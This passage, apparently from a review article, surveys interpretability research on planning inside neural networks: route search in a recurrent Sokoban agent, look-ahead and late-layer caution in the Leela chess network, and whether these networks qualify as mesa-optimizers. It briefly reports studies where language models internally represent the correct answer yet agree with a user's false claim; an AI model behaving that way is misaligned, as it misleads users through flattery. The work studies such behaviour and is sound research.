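To correct this, the researchers multiplied the weights that update and maintain the hidden state by 1.2, without retraining. The agent could then solve zigzag levels of up to 25 by 25 squares, although it had failed at 16 by 16. It could also solve versions of the dead-end level up to 40 by 40, where it had failed at 30 by 30.

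A larger increase can do harm. With a factor of 1.4, the route on the 40-by-40 level got stuck in a loop that the network could no longer back out of, and values elsewhere on the board changed erratically. A hypothetical example shows why the useful range is narrow. If each extension passed on 0.8 of a square's strength, a route would have 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, of its strength left after ten squares. Multiplying the weight by 1.2 would raise the 0.8 to 0.96 and leave 0.96¹⁰, or about 66%. Multiplying it by 1.4 would raise the 0.8 to 1.12, so the strength would grow with every square and even a bad route would be hard to erase.

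The repair supports the diagnosis that signals were fading. It supports the detailed account of the path channels' roles less strongly, because scaling only their kernels worked less well than scaling all the weights that feed the hidden state.

### Other networks, and what is missing

Taufeeque and colleagues trained four more agents of the same design from different random starting weights. They replaced manual inspection with an automatic rule that labels a channel as a path channel if it predicts moves in some direction well enough. With this rule, they found 28 to 36 path channels for boxes and agents in each network, including short-term and long-term ones. All four networks had extension kernels that carry activity forwards and backwards, and most showed the expected pattern of suppression between directions.

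The replication covers the channels and the average weights between them, but the researchers do not report repeating the edits and ablations on these agents. The automatic rule's labels for box and agent channels in the original network had an F1 score of 73.7 out of 100 against the manual labels.

They also traced when the suppression appeared in the original agent's training. They compared the average weight s from each direction's channels to themselves with the average weight x between different directions, using the index

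(s − x) / (|s| + |x|).

The index jumped from −1 to +1 at about 19 million steps, less than 1% of the way through training. It equals +1 whenever s is positive and x is negative, however small they are, so the jump shows only when the two weights acquired the right signs. The mechanism may not have been fully working by then, and both weights continued to grow in magnitude afterwards. This timing fits the earlier finding that most of the benefit from extra thinking time appeared within the first 70 million steps.

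The clear pattern in the extension kernels comes from averaging them. Many of the individual kernels that connect one box-down channel to another have this pattern, but most do not. The network adds up the kernels' contributions, so their combined effect may still match what the average suggests.

Two of the agent's behaviors remain unexplained. It sometimes pushes one box part of the way, switches to a second, and returns to the first to save steps, but the researchers do not know how it decides when to switch. Its route can also depend on details that seem irrelevant. Moving the agent by one square or slightly changing an obstacle's shape can lead it to a different plan, even though the change does not make that plan any better.

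It is also unclear how much the algorithm depends on the recurrent design. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues found that a probe could predict the directions of boxes in a feedforward Sokoban network with an F1 score of 84.5. That network cannot carry a route from one move to the next, so it has to build a new one each time. Nobody has worked out from its weights how it does this.

### Values that ignore distance

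A value function scores how good a situation or plan is. Taufeeque and colleagues argue that the strength of the arrows plays a similar role in this agent. A route becomes stronger when it connects to a target and weaker when it meets an obstacle. The extension kernels spread these changes along the route, and the agent chooses the strongest direction. The arrow strengths therefore represent both where the box should go and how good that route is.

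These strengths don't match the training reward, which deducts 0.1 points for every step. In a level with two routes to a target, one of 13 squares and the other of 7, the researchers started the agent with all but the last two squares of each route already drawn in its hidden state. Both routes reached the target, but the longer one arrived with the higher activation and suppressed the shorter one, even though its six extra pushes would lose the agent 0.6 points. When the longer route had three squares left to draw and the shorter one had two, the shorter route won.

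The agent's choice depended on how soon and how strongly each route connected to the target. In ordinary play this usually favours short routes, because all routes grow at about the same speed and short ones have fewer squares to fill. The agent can therefore behave as though it minimised distance even if it doesn't compare distances. The researchers had to write an unusual state into its memory to separate the effect of distance from that of the connection, so the experiment shows what the mechanism responds to, not a mistake the agent often makes.

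The agent's separate estimate of future reward reflects the number of remaining steps, but the agent apparently doesn't use it to choose between routes. This helps explain why Taufeeque and colleagues found no plan values in 2024. They probed for the reward estimate, which is the wrong quantity if the choice depends on the strength of the arrows.

### Whether this is search

Taufeeque and colleagues (2025) list four parts that a search algorithm needs: a representation of states, a transition model, a rule for choosing what to explore next, and a way to evaluate the results. The agent has a counterpart to each, but these counterparts differ from the parts of the algorithms described earlier.

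| | A\* | AlphaZero's tree search | Sokoban agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it extends | sequences of complete positions | sequences of complete positions | fragments of route on one board |
| How it gets the effect of a move | rules of the game | rules of the game | learned extension kernels |
| What it extends next | the position with the lowest estimated total cost | moves that look promising or that it has seldom tried | all fragments at once, straight ahead first |
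| How it chooses | length of the finished path | number of simulations through each move | strongest direction at each square |

The third row may explain why the agent's thinking time was only weakly related to the number of positions A\* examines. A\* examines one position at a time, so it takes longer on a level with many false trails. A network that extends every fragment at once should be limited more by the length of a route and by how far a negative value has to travel back. Agents do need more time for longer corridors, which fits this explanation, but nobody has tested it directly.

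In the level with two equally good routes, both routes are active at once, and removing known connections stops the network from choosing between them. Taufeeque and colleagues lacked this evidence in 2024, when they concluded with low confidence that the agent did not search. Their definition of search allows the competing plans to be partial, so the algorithm counts as search over routes for a box. The later evidence should outweigh the earlier failure to find search.

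It is a limited kind of search, because the comparison happens separately at each square and the measure of quality is crude. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues claim only "sort of a value function" in *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, their slides for a 2026 conference talk on the work, although they also call the agent a mesa-optimizer. A strong arrow reflects a connection to a target and no known obstacles, but it doesn't represent a predicted position in which, say, the other three boxes can still reach their targets.

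Solving a level also requires the agent to match boxes with targets and put the pushes in a workable order. The experiments on competing routes each involve a single box, and none shows the agent choosing between two complete solutions for four boxes. The agent may reach a complete solution only by repairing the routes of individual boxes until they no longer conflict.

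## Look-ahead inside a chess network

The Sokoban agent can keep extending its routes from one move to the next. Leela's policy network chooses each move in a single forward pass and carries nothing over, so it must work out any future moves within 15 layers. Chess also has an opponent, so the value of a move can depend on the opponent's reply.

### A network trained to match a search

The network that Jenner and colleagues studied has 109 million parameters. Each of the 64 squares has its own residual stream of 768 numbers, and each layer has 24 attention heads. The score of a move depends directly on the final activations at only two squares, the source square where the piece stands and the target square where it lands:

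score(s → t) = a(h_s) · b(h_t).

Here h_s and h_t are the final activations at the two squares, and a and b are small learned networks. A softmax over the legal moves turns the scores into probabilities. Since information about the current move has to end up on that move's squares, Jenner and colleagues guessed that the network also stores information about future moves on the squares of those moves.

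Like AlphaZero's network, this one learned to match how a tree search had divided its visits among the possible moves (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, 2025). The searches came from an earlier Leela network. In *Chessformer* (2026), Monroe, Eilender and colleagues trained later Leela networks in a similar way and found that it hardly mattered whether a convolutional network or a transformer had guided the search. This suggests that the strength of the search-aided player matters more than its type of network.

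The training targets contain only the share of search visits for each move in the current position, not the line of play that led the search to prefer one of them. Taking future moves into account would help the network match these targets, but if its activations encode a later move, it learned to store that move without being directly rewarded for it. The look-ahead finding may not carry over to networks trained without search.

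Strong play alone is weak evidence of look-ahead. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) had already shown in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* that a network can play well without search at play time. They used Stockfish 16 to estimate the chance of winning after each legal move in positions from ten million human games, which gave 15.3 billion estimates. They trained a 270-million-parameter transformer to predict these estimates and had it play the move with the highest prediction. It reached a blitz rating of 2895 against people on Lichess, which is grandmaster level, and 2299 against other programs. It also solved 95.4% of a set of puzzles, only 1.33% of which began from positions in its training data.

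Ruoss and colleagues also compared smaller networks with equal numbers of parameters but different numbers of layers. The networks solved 54.7% of puzzles with two layers, 79.5% with eight, 81.3% with 16 and 79.5% with 32, with an odd dip at four. The researchers had reasoned that deeper networks could carry out more steps of a repeated computation such as search. The gain from depth fits this idea, but many other computations also need several layers. In the same study's tournament, a Leela policy network scored 2292 by itself and 2858 with 400 simulations of tree search, so its internal computation is a poor substitute for tree search.

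### Puzzles that only the stronger network solves

Jenner and colleagues needed positions where rules of thumb were unlikely to be enough, so they started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles. Each puzzle has one winning move and a principal variation, the best line for both sides. They count each side's turn as one move, so the player makes the first and third moves and the opponent makes the second.

They filtered the puzzles with a much weaker network of 390,000 parameters. They discarded a puzzle if this network gave any of the player's moves a probability above 10%, or if Leela's network gave any of them less than 50%. The weaker network also had to give the opponent's reply at least 50%, so that the third move would not depend on a difficult choice by the opponent. About 22,500 puzzles remained.

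Activation patching also required an altered version of each puzzle position. A program generated a few hundred candidates by adding a pawn, removing a pawn or moving another piece. It kept those that lowered Leela's probability for the correct move to below 10% but reduced the weaker network's log odds for that move by no more than 0.2. From these, it chose the one that changed the weaker network's move probabilities least. The program would usually reject a change that let an enemy pawn capture the piece on its target square, because this would also lower the weaker network's log odds for the correct move too much.

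### A knight sacrifice

In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, checking the black king on h8. Black's only reply is to capture the knight with the pawn on h7. This opens the column in front of the king, and White moves a rook from d4 to h4 for checkmate.

The altered position differs on h6, a square between h4 and the king, where a piece would block the rook's check. Jenner and colleagues patched one square at a time, and the most important square changed from layer to layer:

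| Layers | Square with the largest effect | Its role |
|---|---|---|
| Early | h6 | where the two positions differ |
| Middle | h4 | target of the third move, by the rook |
| Late | g6 | target of the first move, by the knight |

The contents of h4 are the same in both positions, so the activations there can differ only because earlier layers brought in information from other squares, such as whether something stands on h6. A rook on h4 would not give check in the present position, because the pawn on h7 blocks it. The square matters because of what the rook can do there after Black captures the knight.

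The same sequence appears in the averages over all the puzzles. Patching the third move's target square at the tenth layer caused the drop of 1.88 in log odds reported earlier. For comparison, the researchers excluded the altered square and the first move's target, then took the most influential of the other squares in each puzzle. Patching these squares lowered the log odds by an average of 0.55, which would reduce a probability of 50% only to about 37%.

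### Carrying the later move back to the first

An attention head computes a weight for every pair of squares, 4,096 in all, which determines how much information it carries from one to the other. When Jenner and colleagues patched the output of one head at a time, L12H12, a head in layer 12, had by far the largest average effect. In 29.8% of puzzles, its largest weight was the one from the third move's target square to the first move's. In the knight sacrifice, that means from h4 to g6.

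Setting this one weight to zero lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 18%. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero together had a much smaller effect. The network computes about 1.5 million attention weights for each position, so this is unusually precise evidence that a future move influences the present choice through a specific route. But in most puzzles the effect was smaller than 1.5, so the network must often have other ways to reach the same decision.

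The network must also compute what the third move would achieve. Jenner and colleagues identified 78 heads, out of 360, whose attention follows the way one type of piece moves: 22 for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. They then blocked the relevant piece's heads from carrying information out of the third move's target square, except to the square where the piece starts. In the example, this would stop the rook heads from passing on the information that a rook on h4 attacks the king. The intervention lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles whose lines continue beyond the third move. Blocking the heads for other pieces, or a random square, had little effect.

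Finally, they trained a probe to name the third move. Given the first move's target square t₁, it scores every square y by

(U h_y) · (V h_t₁),

plus a learned bias, where U and V are learned tables that reduce the 768 activations at a square to 32 numbers. This is also how an attention head compares two squares, so the probe tests for information in a form that a head could use. The 92% accuracy reported earlier is for the third move's target square, after layer 12. A second probe of the same form then looks for the square where the piece starts.

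### Sacrifices and missing replies

These results apply to a highly selected set of positions. In 83% of the puzzles, compared with 47% before filtering, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually because the opponent captures a sacrificed piece. Most of the effects also appear in the other puzzles, but more weakly. L12H12 is an exception, because in those puzzles its other 4,095 weights matter more than the one that leads from the third move to the first. The selection also excludes puzzles that the network gets wrong. However, Sandmann and colleagues later obtained similar results on positions where the network finds the right move in an intermediate layer but plays a different one.

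The patching experiments revealed little about the opponent's reply. Disturbing the second move's target square had no large effect, even in puzzles where that square differs from the first move's. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the reply may be too obvious in these puzzles to matter much. Alternatively, hiding the opponent's best reply may not make the first move look worse. If the network lost the information that Black can take the knight on g6, for example, the knight move might look even better.

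### Five and seven moves ahead

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended these tests on the same network to the fifth and seventh moves, the player's third and fourth in the line. Cruz sorted the puzzles by which moves land on the same square. The knight sacrifice has the pattern 112, because the first two moves land on one square and the third on another. In the pattern 123, all three moves land on different squares.

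Patching the fifth move's target square affected the choice of the first move in most kinds of puzzle, but by very different amounts. The effect was strong for the pattern 11223, where the opponent twice captures the piece that has just moved and the player then moves somewhere new. It was barely visible for 11233, where the player's fifth move captures the piece that the opponent has just moved. The effect of patching the third move's target square also depended on the pattern, as did that of the seventh to some extent. L12H12 also carried information back from the fifth move in some patterns. The network therefore seems to reuse the same mechanisms at different depths, and probably doesn't have a separate rule for each.

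The network also relies on different heads in different positions. L12H12 matters most when the line ends in checkmate, while another head in the same layer matters more when it doesn't. For some patterns, such as 123, no single head stood out.

The evidence for the seventh move is weak. Cruz collected about 2,200 puzzles with seven moves, and patching the seventh move's square had only a small effect. A probe for that square did only slightly better than one on a random network. Cruz concludes that the seventh move is near the limit of the network's look-ahead.

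Cruz also found more information about the opponent than patching had revealed. In puzzles where all five moves land on different squares, probes could read the opponent's moves from the activations with high accuracy. Disturbing those squares still had no strong direct effect, so it is unclear how the network uses this information.

### Two lines at once

To test whether the network considers more than one line, Cruz looked for puzzles with two plausible lines. The network had to give each first move a probability of at least 30%, and each later move in its line at least 70%. The player's moves in the two lines had to land on four different squares. Cruz also excluded puzzles whose best line ended in checkmate. About 600 of the four million Lichess puzzles met all the conditions.

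Patching the target square of the third move in one line often made the network more likely to choose the first move of the other. Information about where each line leads therefore affects the choice between A and B. In these puzzles, L12H12 carried information from the third move to the first within each line, with little sign of information crossing between the lines.

This is weaker evidence of a comparison than it seems, because the probabilities of all the moves must add up to 100%. Suppose A and B each have a probability of 45% and the other moves share 10%. If patching halves B's weight before the softmax normalizes the weights, they become 45, 22.5 and 10, and A's probability rises to 45/77.5, or 58%, even though the computation for A hasn't changed. The network could therefore process the two lines independently and combine them only at the output.

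The experiment also has practical limits. Each group contained 36 to 111 puzzles, and the effects were smaller than in puzzles with a single line. The network also clearly preferred one of the two first moves in about half to two-thirds of the puzzles.

### Tracing the computation for each candidate

Patching and single-head ablations cover only small parts of the network. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026), Lin, Jin and colleagues tried to follow much more of the computation in BT4, a newer 15-layer Leela network. They approximated each attention and feedforward layer with a sparse version that has 16,384 features, only 30 of which are active on any square. Many features have a recognisable meaning, such as marking the squares a bishop can reach.

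For each candidate move, they removed features one at a time and kept those whose removal most changed the move's probability. They linked two features if removing the earlier one changed the later one's activation by more than 10%. They call the resulting diagram of the computation behind the move a reasoning pathway.

They applied this method to the same knight sacrifice. The pathway for the move to g6 includes features for the black pawn's control of g6 and for a rook attack from h4. Features in later layers then carry information from h4 to g6. Jenner and colleagues studied a different network, so finding the same route in BT4 supports their result, although this is only one position. In another position, the network chose a queen check that also prevented checkmate on the opponent's next move. The pathway included features for that threat, which is clearer evidence than patching had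 provided that the network represents the opponent's options.

Lin and colleagues then compared the pathways for the network's top two moves, using the 100 most influential features for each. They divided the number of features that the two sets share by the number that appear in either:

| Positions | Average overlap |
|---|---|
| All | 7.05% |
| The top move leads by at least 80 percentage points | 1.63% |
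| The top two moves are within 20 points of each other | 8.39% |
| Both moves have the same source square | 13.7% |
| Randomly chosen features, for comparison | 0.17% |

An overlap of 7% means that the two moves, with 100 features each, share about 13. The pathways also have little effect on each other. In positions where the network strongly prefers one move, removing a feature changed later features on the same pathway by an average of 67.1%, but those on the other move's pathway by 1.8%. Lin and colleagues conclude that the network processes candidate moves in parallel.

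The architecture probably accounts for some of this separation. The network scores each move from that move's source and target squares, so features for different moves tend to be on different squares. The overlap is highest when two moves start from the same square, as this explanation predicts. The sparse layers are also imperfect copies that reproduce at least 60% of the variation in each layer's output, so the pathways may omit important parts of the computation.

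Parallel processing is compatible with search, but the weak links between pathways make it less likely that the network compares candidate moves in detail before producing its output. Without search, BT4 solves 97.0% of puzzles with a checkmate in two and 70.7% of those with a checkmate in five, which takes nine moves counting both players' moves. These results don't show how far the network looks ahead, because it can run again after each reply. It only has to recognise that the first move is strong, and may not need to find the whole line in advance.

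### Skill and deeper layers

Later layers do not necessarily consider moves further in the future. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (Litman, 2026) studied Maia-3, which Monroe and colleagues trained to predict the moves of human players at different ratings. The player's rating is one of its inputs, so a researcher can raise the skill level without changing any weights.

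The version that Litman used has eight layers with 16 attention heads each. Litman removed each head in turn and measured the size e of the change in a move's score. The average layer of the computation is then

Σ ℓe / Σ e,

where ℓ is the head's layer and the sums run over all 128 heads. If removing a head in layer 2 changes the score by 0.6 and removing one in layer 5 changes it by 0.2, and no other head matters, the average is (1.2 + 1.0)/0.8 = 2.75. If the second effect grows to 0.6, the average rises to 3.5, even though the early head matters as much as before.

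Litman raised the rating from 700 to 2500 and measured the shift for forks, which here are moves that attack the king and queen at once. The average moved 0.88 layers deeper for knight forks and 0.52 to 0.55 layers deeper for forks by pawns, bishops and rooks. It moved deeper at each of the 18 steps in rating. For knight forks, the effect of an important early head stayed roughly constant, while the effects of two later heads grew four- to eightfold.

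Litman compares this to research showing that people plan further ahead as they become better at a game. But the shift in Maia-3 isn't specific to moves that need planning. Blunders and quiet moves that attack nothing also shifted, by 0.21 to 0.32 layers. If the shift reflected how far ahead the network looks, it should be larger for longer checkmates. After Litman subtracted the shift for the best other move in the same position, 0.154 layers remained for checkmates in one and 0.115 for checkmates in three, a difference within the margin of error. Sacrifices, the main source of evidence for look-ahead in Leela, showed no measurable extra shift.

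### Look-ahead or search

The experiments give strong evidence that Leela's network looks ahead along a single line, at least in tactical positions with one best continuation. Probes can decode the third move, disturbing the activations at that move's square makes the network worse at choosing the first move, and Jenner and colleagues found part of the mechanism that connects the two. It is less clear how general this procedure is. Cruz acknowledges that the results cannot distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching. The network might have learned the knight sacrifice and the rook's checkmate as one pattern, which would also make h4 important. The network uses the same heads at several distances, which is evidence against it relying on a large collection of unrelated patterns. But none of these experiments shows that the network represents the whole position two or four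 moves later.

Leela's network apparently processes several lines at once, and its output favours the move with the highest score. Taufeeque and colleagues' definition of search also requires each score to reflect an evaluation of where the line leads, and there is no evidence that it does. In the Sokoban agent, researchers found the connections through which one route suppresses another, and removing them stopped the agent from choosing between routes. Nobody has found a similar mechanism in Leela.

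A full search in chess also has to branch on the opponent's turn, because a sacrifice works only if every reply fails. Jenner and colleagues and Cruz both chose puzzles where the reply was easy to predict, so their experiments cannot test for this branching. A more direct test would use positions where only one of several plausible replies refutes a tempting first move. If researchers weakened the network's representation of that reply and the network then played the tempting move, this would be evidence that it checks candidate moves against the opponent's options. The results so far support look-ahead along one line, and probably along a few lines in parallel, but they don't establish a search that compares branches.

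## When the chess network finds the right move and plays another

Sandmann and colleagues repeated the look-ahead tests on puzzles where an earlier layer of Leela's network favours the winning move but the network plays a wrong one. They found look-ahead in most of these positions too, so the mechanism can work normally even when the network plays a bad move.

### Reading a move from every layer

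The layers are numbered from 0 to 14, and normally only the activations after layer 14 reach the module that scores moves. To see what the network would play if it stopped earlier, Sandmann and colleagues adapted the *logit lens*, a technique from language-model research that feeds a middle layer's activations straight into the output module. Leela's layers rescale the residual stream each time they add to it, so the researchers set to zero everything that later layers would add, kept the rescaling, and scored the moves from all 64 squares as usual. This method adds no trained parts. A decoder trained to reproduce the final output would tend to hide the disagreements between layers that they wanted to study.

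They then entered each layer's reading in a tournament as a separate player:

| Reading taken after | Rating |
|---|---|
| Input, before any layer | 351 |
| Layer 0 | 609 |
| Layer 5 | 993 |
| Layer 10 | 1082 |
| Layer 12 | 1356 |
| Layer 13 | 1670 |
| Layer 14 (the normal output) | 2268 |

Playing strength rises quickly up to layer 5, slowly up to about layer 10, and steeply from about layer 11. The move probabilities are about as spread out in early layers as in late ones, and the ranking of moves has almost no correlation with the final ranking until about layer 12, so the later layers do more than raise the probability of a move favored early on.

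Even in puzzles that the network solves, the right move can lose its lead in later layers before regaining it. In one puzzle, a knight sacrifice ranked first after layer 6, with a probability of 27%. A losing queen check ranked higher after layers 9 and 10, and a rook move ranked higher after layer 12, but the sacrifice finished with 88%.

### Forgotten puzzles

In a *forgotten puzzle*, the winning move is the network's top choice after some intermediate layer but not in the final output. Sandmann and colleagues collected 8,648 forgotten puzzles and 23,601 solved ones from the Lichess database, using much the same filters as Jenner and colleagues. They required the network to give each of the player's later moves a probability above 50% once the earlier moves had been played correctly, so it can finish a forgotten puzzle if the first move is played for it.

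In one example, Black can capture on f1 with the queen and give checkmate on the next move. The network gave the capture a probability of 88% after layer 12, 31% after layer 13 and 6% in the final output. It instead moved the queen to c8, with a probability of 37%.

The solution involves a sacrifice in 87.3% of forgotten puzzles, and in 68.3% the network replaces it with a quiet move. The filters favour sacrifices, but sacrifices are also more common in forgotten puzzles than in solved ones (57% compared with 26%) in a more general set of 10,000 puzzles.

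The network has a second output, which estimates the chances of a win, draw or loss. In 97.0% of forgotten puzzles, this estimate is better after the correct move than after the move the network chose. To compare them, the researchers had to play each move and run the network again on the new position. The estimated chance of winning averages only 21.6% in the puzzle position and rises to 75.6% after the correct move. In the queen example, it rises from 1.4% to 99.8%. The 97.0% figure therefore shows that an outside search looking one move further would usually expose the mistake, but not that the network recognised a won position when it chose its move.

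### Look-ahead in the forgotten puzzles

The three tests used on solved puzzles gave similar results here, though the effects of interventions were somewhat smaller:

- **Patching.** Disturbing the third move's target square had an unusually large effect on the probability of the correct first move in the middle and late layers.
- **Ablation.** Removing the single attention weight in L12H12 that links the third move's target square to the first's had a larger effect than removing the head's other 4,095 weights in 61.6% of puzzles. In the queen example, it reduced the probability of the winning capture from 5.8% to 1.0%.
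- **Probing.** Probes identified the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles.

Sandmann and colleagues counted look-ahead as present in a puzzle if patching the third move's target square lowered the log odds of the correct move further than 95% of patches to random squares did. By this standard, look-ahead was present in 85.9% of the 5,597 puzzles they could test, compared with about 5% expected by chance.

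### Right by chance, or for the wrong reason

These results don't show that look-ahead put the winning move in the lead. A puzzle counts as forgotten if the right move leads in any one of 14 intermediate layers, which could happen by chance. If each layer had an independent 5% chance of favouring the right move, about half of all puzzles (1 − 0.95¹⁴ = 51%) would qualify. The layers are far from independent, so this exaggerates the problem, but a layer can also favour the right move without look-ahead. Early layers tend to favour captures, and 77.9% of the solutions are captures. The queen's capture on f1 already leads after layer 0, with 46%, long before the layers that contain the look-ahead heads.

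A stricter test is to remove the look-ahead and see whether the right move loses its lead. The right move led after layer 13 in 3,781 of the forgotten puzzles. In these puzzles, Sandmann and colleagues cut the look-ahead weight in head L12H12 and a similar one in L13H3. The right move then lost its lead in 32.2% of them, compared with 8.4% when they instead cut the strongest other weight in each head.

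The 32.2% amounts to about 1,200 puzzles, or 14% of the whole set, and some of those would probably have changed after any cut. It is still a low estimate of the role of look-ahead, because the same information can travel by other routes. For a minority of forgotten puzzles, then, there is direct evidence that look-ahead produced the solution and later computation discarded it. This is plausible for many of the others, but an early preference for captures or checks could also explain why the right move was ahead earlier.

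The readings might also be misleading, because the output module never received middle-layer activations during training, though this is less of a concern close to the output. In 63.4% of forgotten puzzles, the right move still ranks first after the last layer's attention heads have run, when only that layer's feedforward step remains. The feedforward step therefore evidently causes much of the forgetting.

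### A late preference for safe play

Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the late layers favour safe moves. To measure this, they used Stockfish 8, a version of the chess engine with handwritten formulas for properties such as king safety and threats. For a property c, they calculated how much each legal move m would change it, and averaged these changes using the move probabilities π at a given layer:

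Δc = Σ π(m) × [c(after m) − c(before m)].

Suppose that a quiet move improves the safety of the player's king by 10 points and a sacrifice reduces it by 40. If a layer gives the quiet move a probability of 70% and the sacrifice 30%, the average change in king safety is 7 − 12 = −5. If a later layer gives them 90% and 10%, the average is 9 − 4 = +5. Across 10,000 positions from computer chess games, early and middle layers favoured moves that create threats and expose the opponent's king. Later layers shifted towards moves that protect the player's own king and reduce the opponent's threats.

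The researchers then tried to reverse the shift with a steering vector. They calculated which change to the activations would most increase the network's preference for reducing the opponent's threats, averaged it over ordinary positions, and subtracted this average from the activations at every square after layer 13. The network then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles, none of which they had used to choose the property, layer or strength. On the general set of 10,000, its success rate rose from 88.6% to about 92.4%. It solved 519 puzzles it had previously failed and failed 129 it had previously solved. Random vectors had a much smaller effect.

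This is good evidence that a preference for safety contributes to the failures. However, nearly all the solutions begin with a capture, check or sacrifice, so any push towards forcing moves should help, even if it doesn't reduce a preference for safety. With steering, the network also solved 34.4% of the general puzzles that no layer had solved, where there was no correct answer from an earlier layer to recover.

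Sandmann and colleagues tested whether their safety measures only identified forcing moves. The Stockfish properties that better distinguished captures, checks, sacrifices and quiet moves tended to recover more forgotten puzzles, with a correlation of 0.45. But three of the four safety measures recovered clearly more puzzles than this relationship predicts.

Further evidence comes from steering at layer 2, which recovered 240 forgotten puzzles in the general set. About three-quarters of the gain in the correct move's log odds appeared only in the last layer, so steering worked mainly by weakening the late suppression of the right move rather than by making middle layers favour it more strongly. The researchers have not identified which weights produce the preference for safety.

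### Whether the training target was at fault

Sandmann and colleagues tested whether the search that supplied the network's training targets also favored the safe moves, by running it on every forgotten puzzle with the settings used in training. On average, the correct move received 93.1% of the search's visits, and it was the most visited move in 99.4% of puzzles. In 77.5% of puzzles, the output after layer 13 was closer to this distribution of visits than the final output was. They conclude that the error comes from the network rather than its training target.

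These positions probably never occurred in training. If they had, the network would have received a strong signal to play the winning move. Sandmann and colleagues think the network learned a preference that is sensible in most games and applied it to positions where it is not.

The last layer is useful overall. In the two puzzle sets together, it replaces layer 13's correct choice with another move in about 3,800 puzzles, but corrects layer 13's choice in about 5,500. It also adds about 600 rating points in the tournament. Layer 13 can be seen as a weaker player that takes more risks, which happens to help in positions selected for their surprising sacrifices.

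When Leela plays with its usual search, the search corrects most of the errors, but it takes longer because the network gives the right move a low probability. After examining eight positions, the search chose the correct move in 53.7% of forgotten puzzles when it used the final output, and in 75.3% when it used the output after layer 13. After 2,048 positions, both figures were above 99%.

### A missed checkmate in one

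Lin and colleagues found a related failure in BT4, the newer Leela network in which they traced the computation for each candidate move. BT4 solves 99.6% of mate-in-one puzzles. But in one position where White can checkmate with the queen capture Qxh7+, it gave that move a probability of 28.8% and gave 35.8% to a pawn capture, fxg7+.

The cause seems to involve White's own pawn on g2, which has no part in the checkmate. When Lin and colleagues removed the pawn, the probability of Qxh7+ rose to 91.7%. When they left the pawn in place but removed the network's feature that detects it, the probability rose almost as much, to 90.6%. They propose that the pawn makes White's queen and king seem well defended, which biases the network towards caution. They call this "defensive fixation".

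There is strong evidence that the pawn matters, but weaker evidence for the rest of the explanation. Removing the pawn feature reduced the activity of another feature, which responds to queen exchanges and tends to be more active when the player's queen is protected. Directly suppressing that second feature raised the probability of Qxh7+ by only 3.6 percentage points, a small part of the 62-point change, so the pawn feature must affect the move mostly in other ways.

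Both teams blame excessive caution. Lin and colleagues trace it to the features for one pawn in one position, whereas Sandmann and colleagues describe a general shift in the late layers. Both could be right if the pawn features contribute to that shift, but nobody has tested this. It is also not known whether Qxh7+ was the top move in an earlier layer of BT4, as it would be in a forgotten puzzle. The preferred move, fxg7+, is also an awkward example of safe play, because it is a capture that gives check.

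### An algorithm's influence and its control

Showing that an algorithm inside a network affects the output does not establish that it decides the output. In the queen example, the look-ahead weight makes the winning capture several times more probable, but the network still plays something else. Someone who knew only about the look-ahead heads would have wrongly predicted the capture. Predicting the network's choice also requires knowing what else contributes to each move's score, and how strongly. Because these other contributions can outweigh look-ahead, a wrong move is weak evidence that the network cannot compute the right one.

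Researchers have found similar patterns in some small language models. *In-Context Fixation* (2026) studies prompts whose worked examples have misleading labels. In Llama-3.2-1B, which has 16 layers, readings from layers 9 to 11 gave the right answer almost every time, but accuracy fell to 0% by layer 14. With the control prompts it also fell, but only to 49%, so the misleading labels account for only part of the drop. Patching confirmed that activations in a few middle and upper layers caused most of the difference between the two kinds of prompt.

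Not every model shows this pattern. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) examines models that agree with a user's false claim. In Gemma-2-2B-IT and Mistral-7B, the signal for the correct answer peaked in the middle layers, at 127% and 89% above its final strength. In the much larger Llama-3.1-70B, the signal was strongest in the final layer, with no sign that later layers had suppressed an earlier answer.

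## Do these networks qualify as mesa-optimizers?

A network can look ahead, or keep track of where the cheese is, without being a mesa-optimizer. Hubinger and colleagues' definition has four conditions. The network must have a space of options, such as moves or plans, and run a process that searches it. It must also explicitly represent an objective, and the search must select options because they score well on that objective.

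All four conditions concern the algorithm inside the network, so good play can't establish any of them. Hubinger and colleagues give TreeQN as an example of a network that does qualify as an optimizer. It runs a tree search over its own representations of future states before estimating how good an action is. Programmers designed that search, but an ordinary agent might in principle learn something similar. Hubinger and colleagues also caution that the mesa-optimizer would be the network itself, running an optimization algorithm, and not a small agent inside it.

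### Four networks against four conditions

The Othello network trained on random games is the easiest case. All legal moves are equally likely in its training data, so there is no best move to find. Its neurons compute which squares are legal, and the output spreads the probability over them. This can be described as scoring 60 squares for legality, but search must involve more than scoring each possible output. An image classifier also scores every label and reports the highest, and Hubinger and colleagues say that such classifiers do not, in general, perform optimization.

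The maze agent represents the cheese's location, but that location is an objective only if the agent uses it to rank plans. Nobody has found such a ranking or worked out how the agent finds its way around walls, so it is unknown whether the agent is a mesa-optimizer.

Leela's network processes several possible moves, and its estimate of the chance of winning is an obvious candidate for an objective. But that estimate comes from a separate output and describes the current position, so Sandmann and colleagues had to play each move and run the network again to find which one gave the best estimate. Nothing yet shows that the network ranks moves by their predicted chance of winning during the single pass in which it chooses one. *Pacing Outside the Box* (2024), a post by the Sokoban team at the research organisation FAR AI, suggests that Leela probably plans but is "not clearly doing iterative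 planning".

| Network | Options | Search | Objective inside | Selection by it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Othello-GPT | squares | no sign of any | no sign of one | no |
| Maze agent | unknown | not found | cheese location only | not shown |
| Sokoban agent | partial routes for a box | yes | strength of each route | yes, for one box at a time |
| Leela | candidate moves | look-ahead, no comparison of branches shown | chance of winning, role unclear | not shown |

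### The claim about the Sokoban agent

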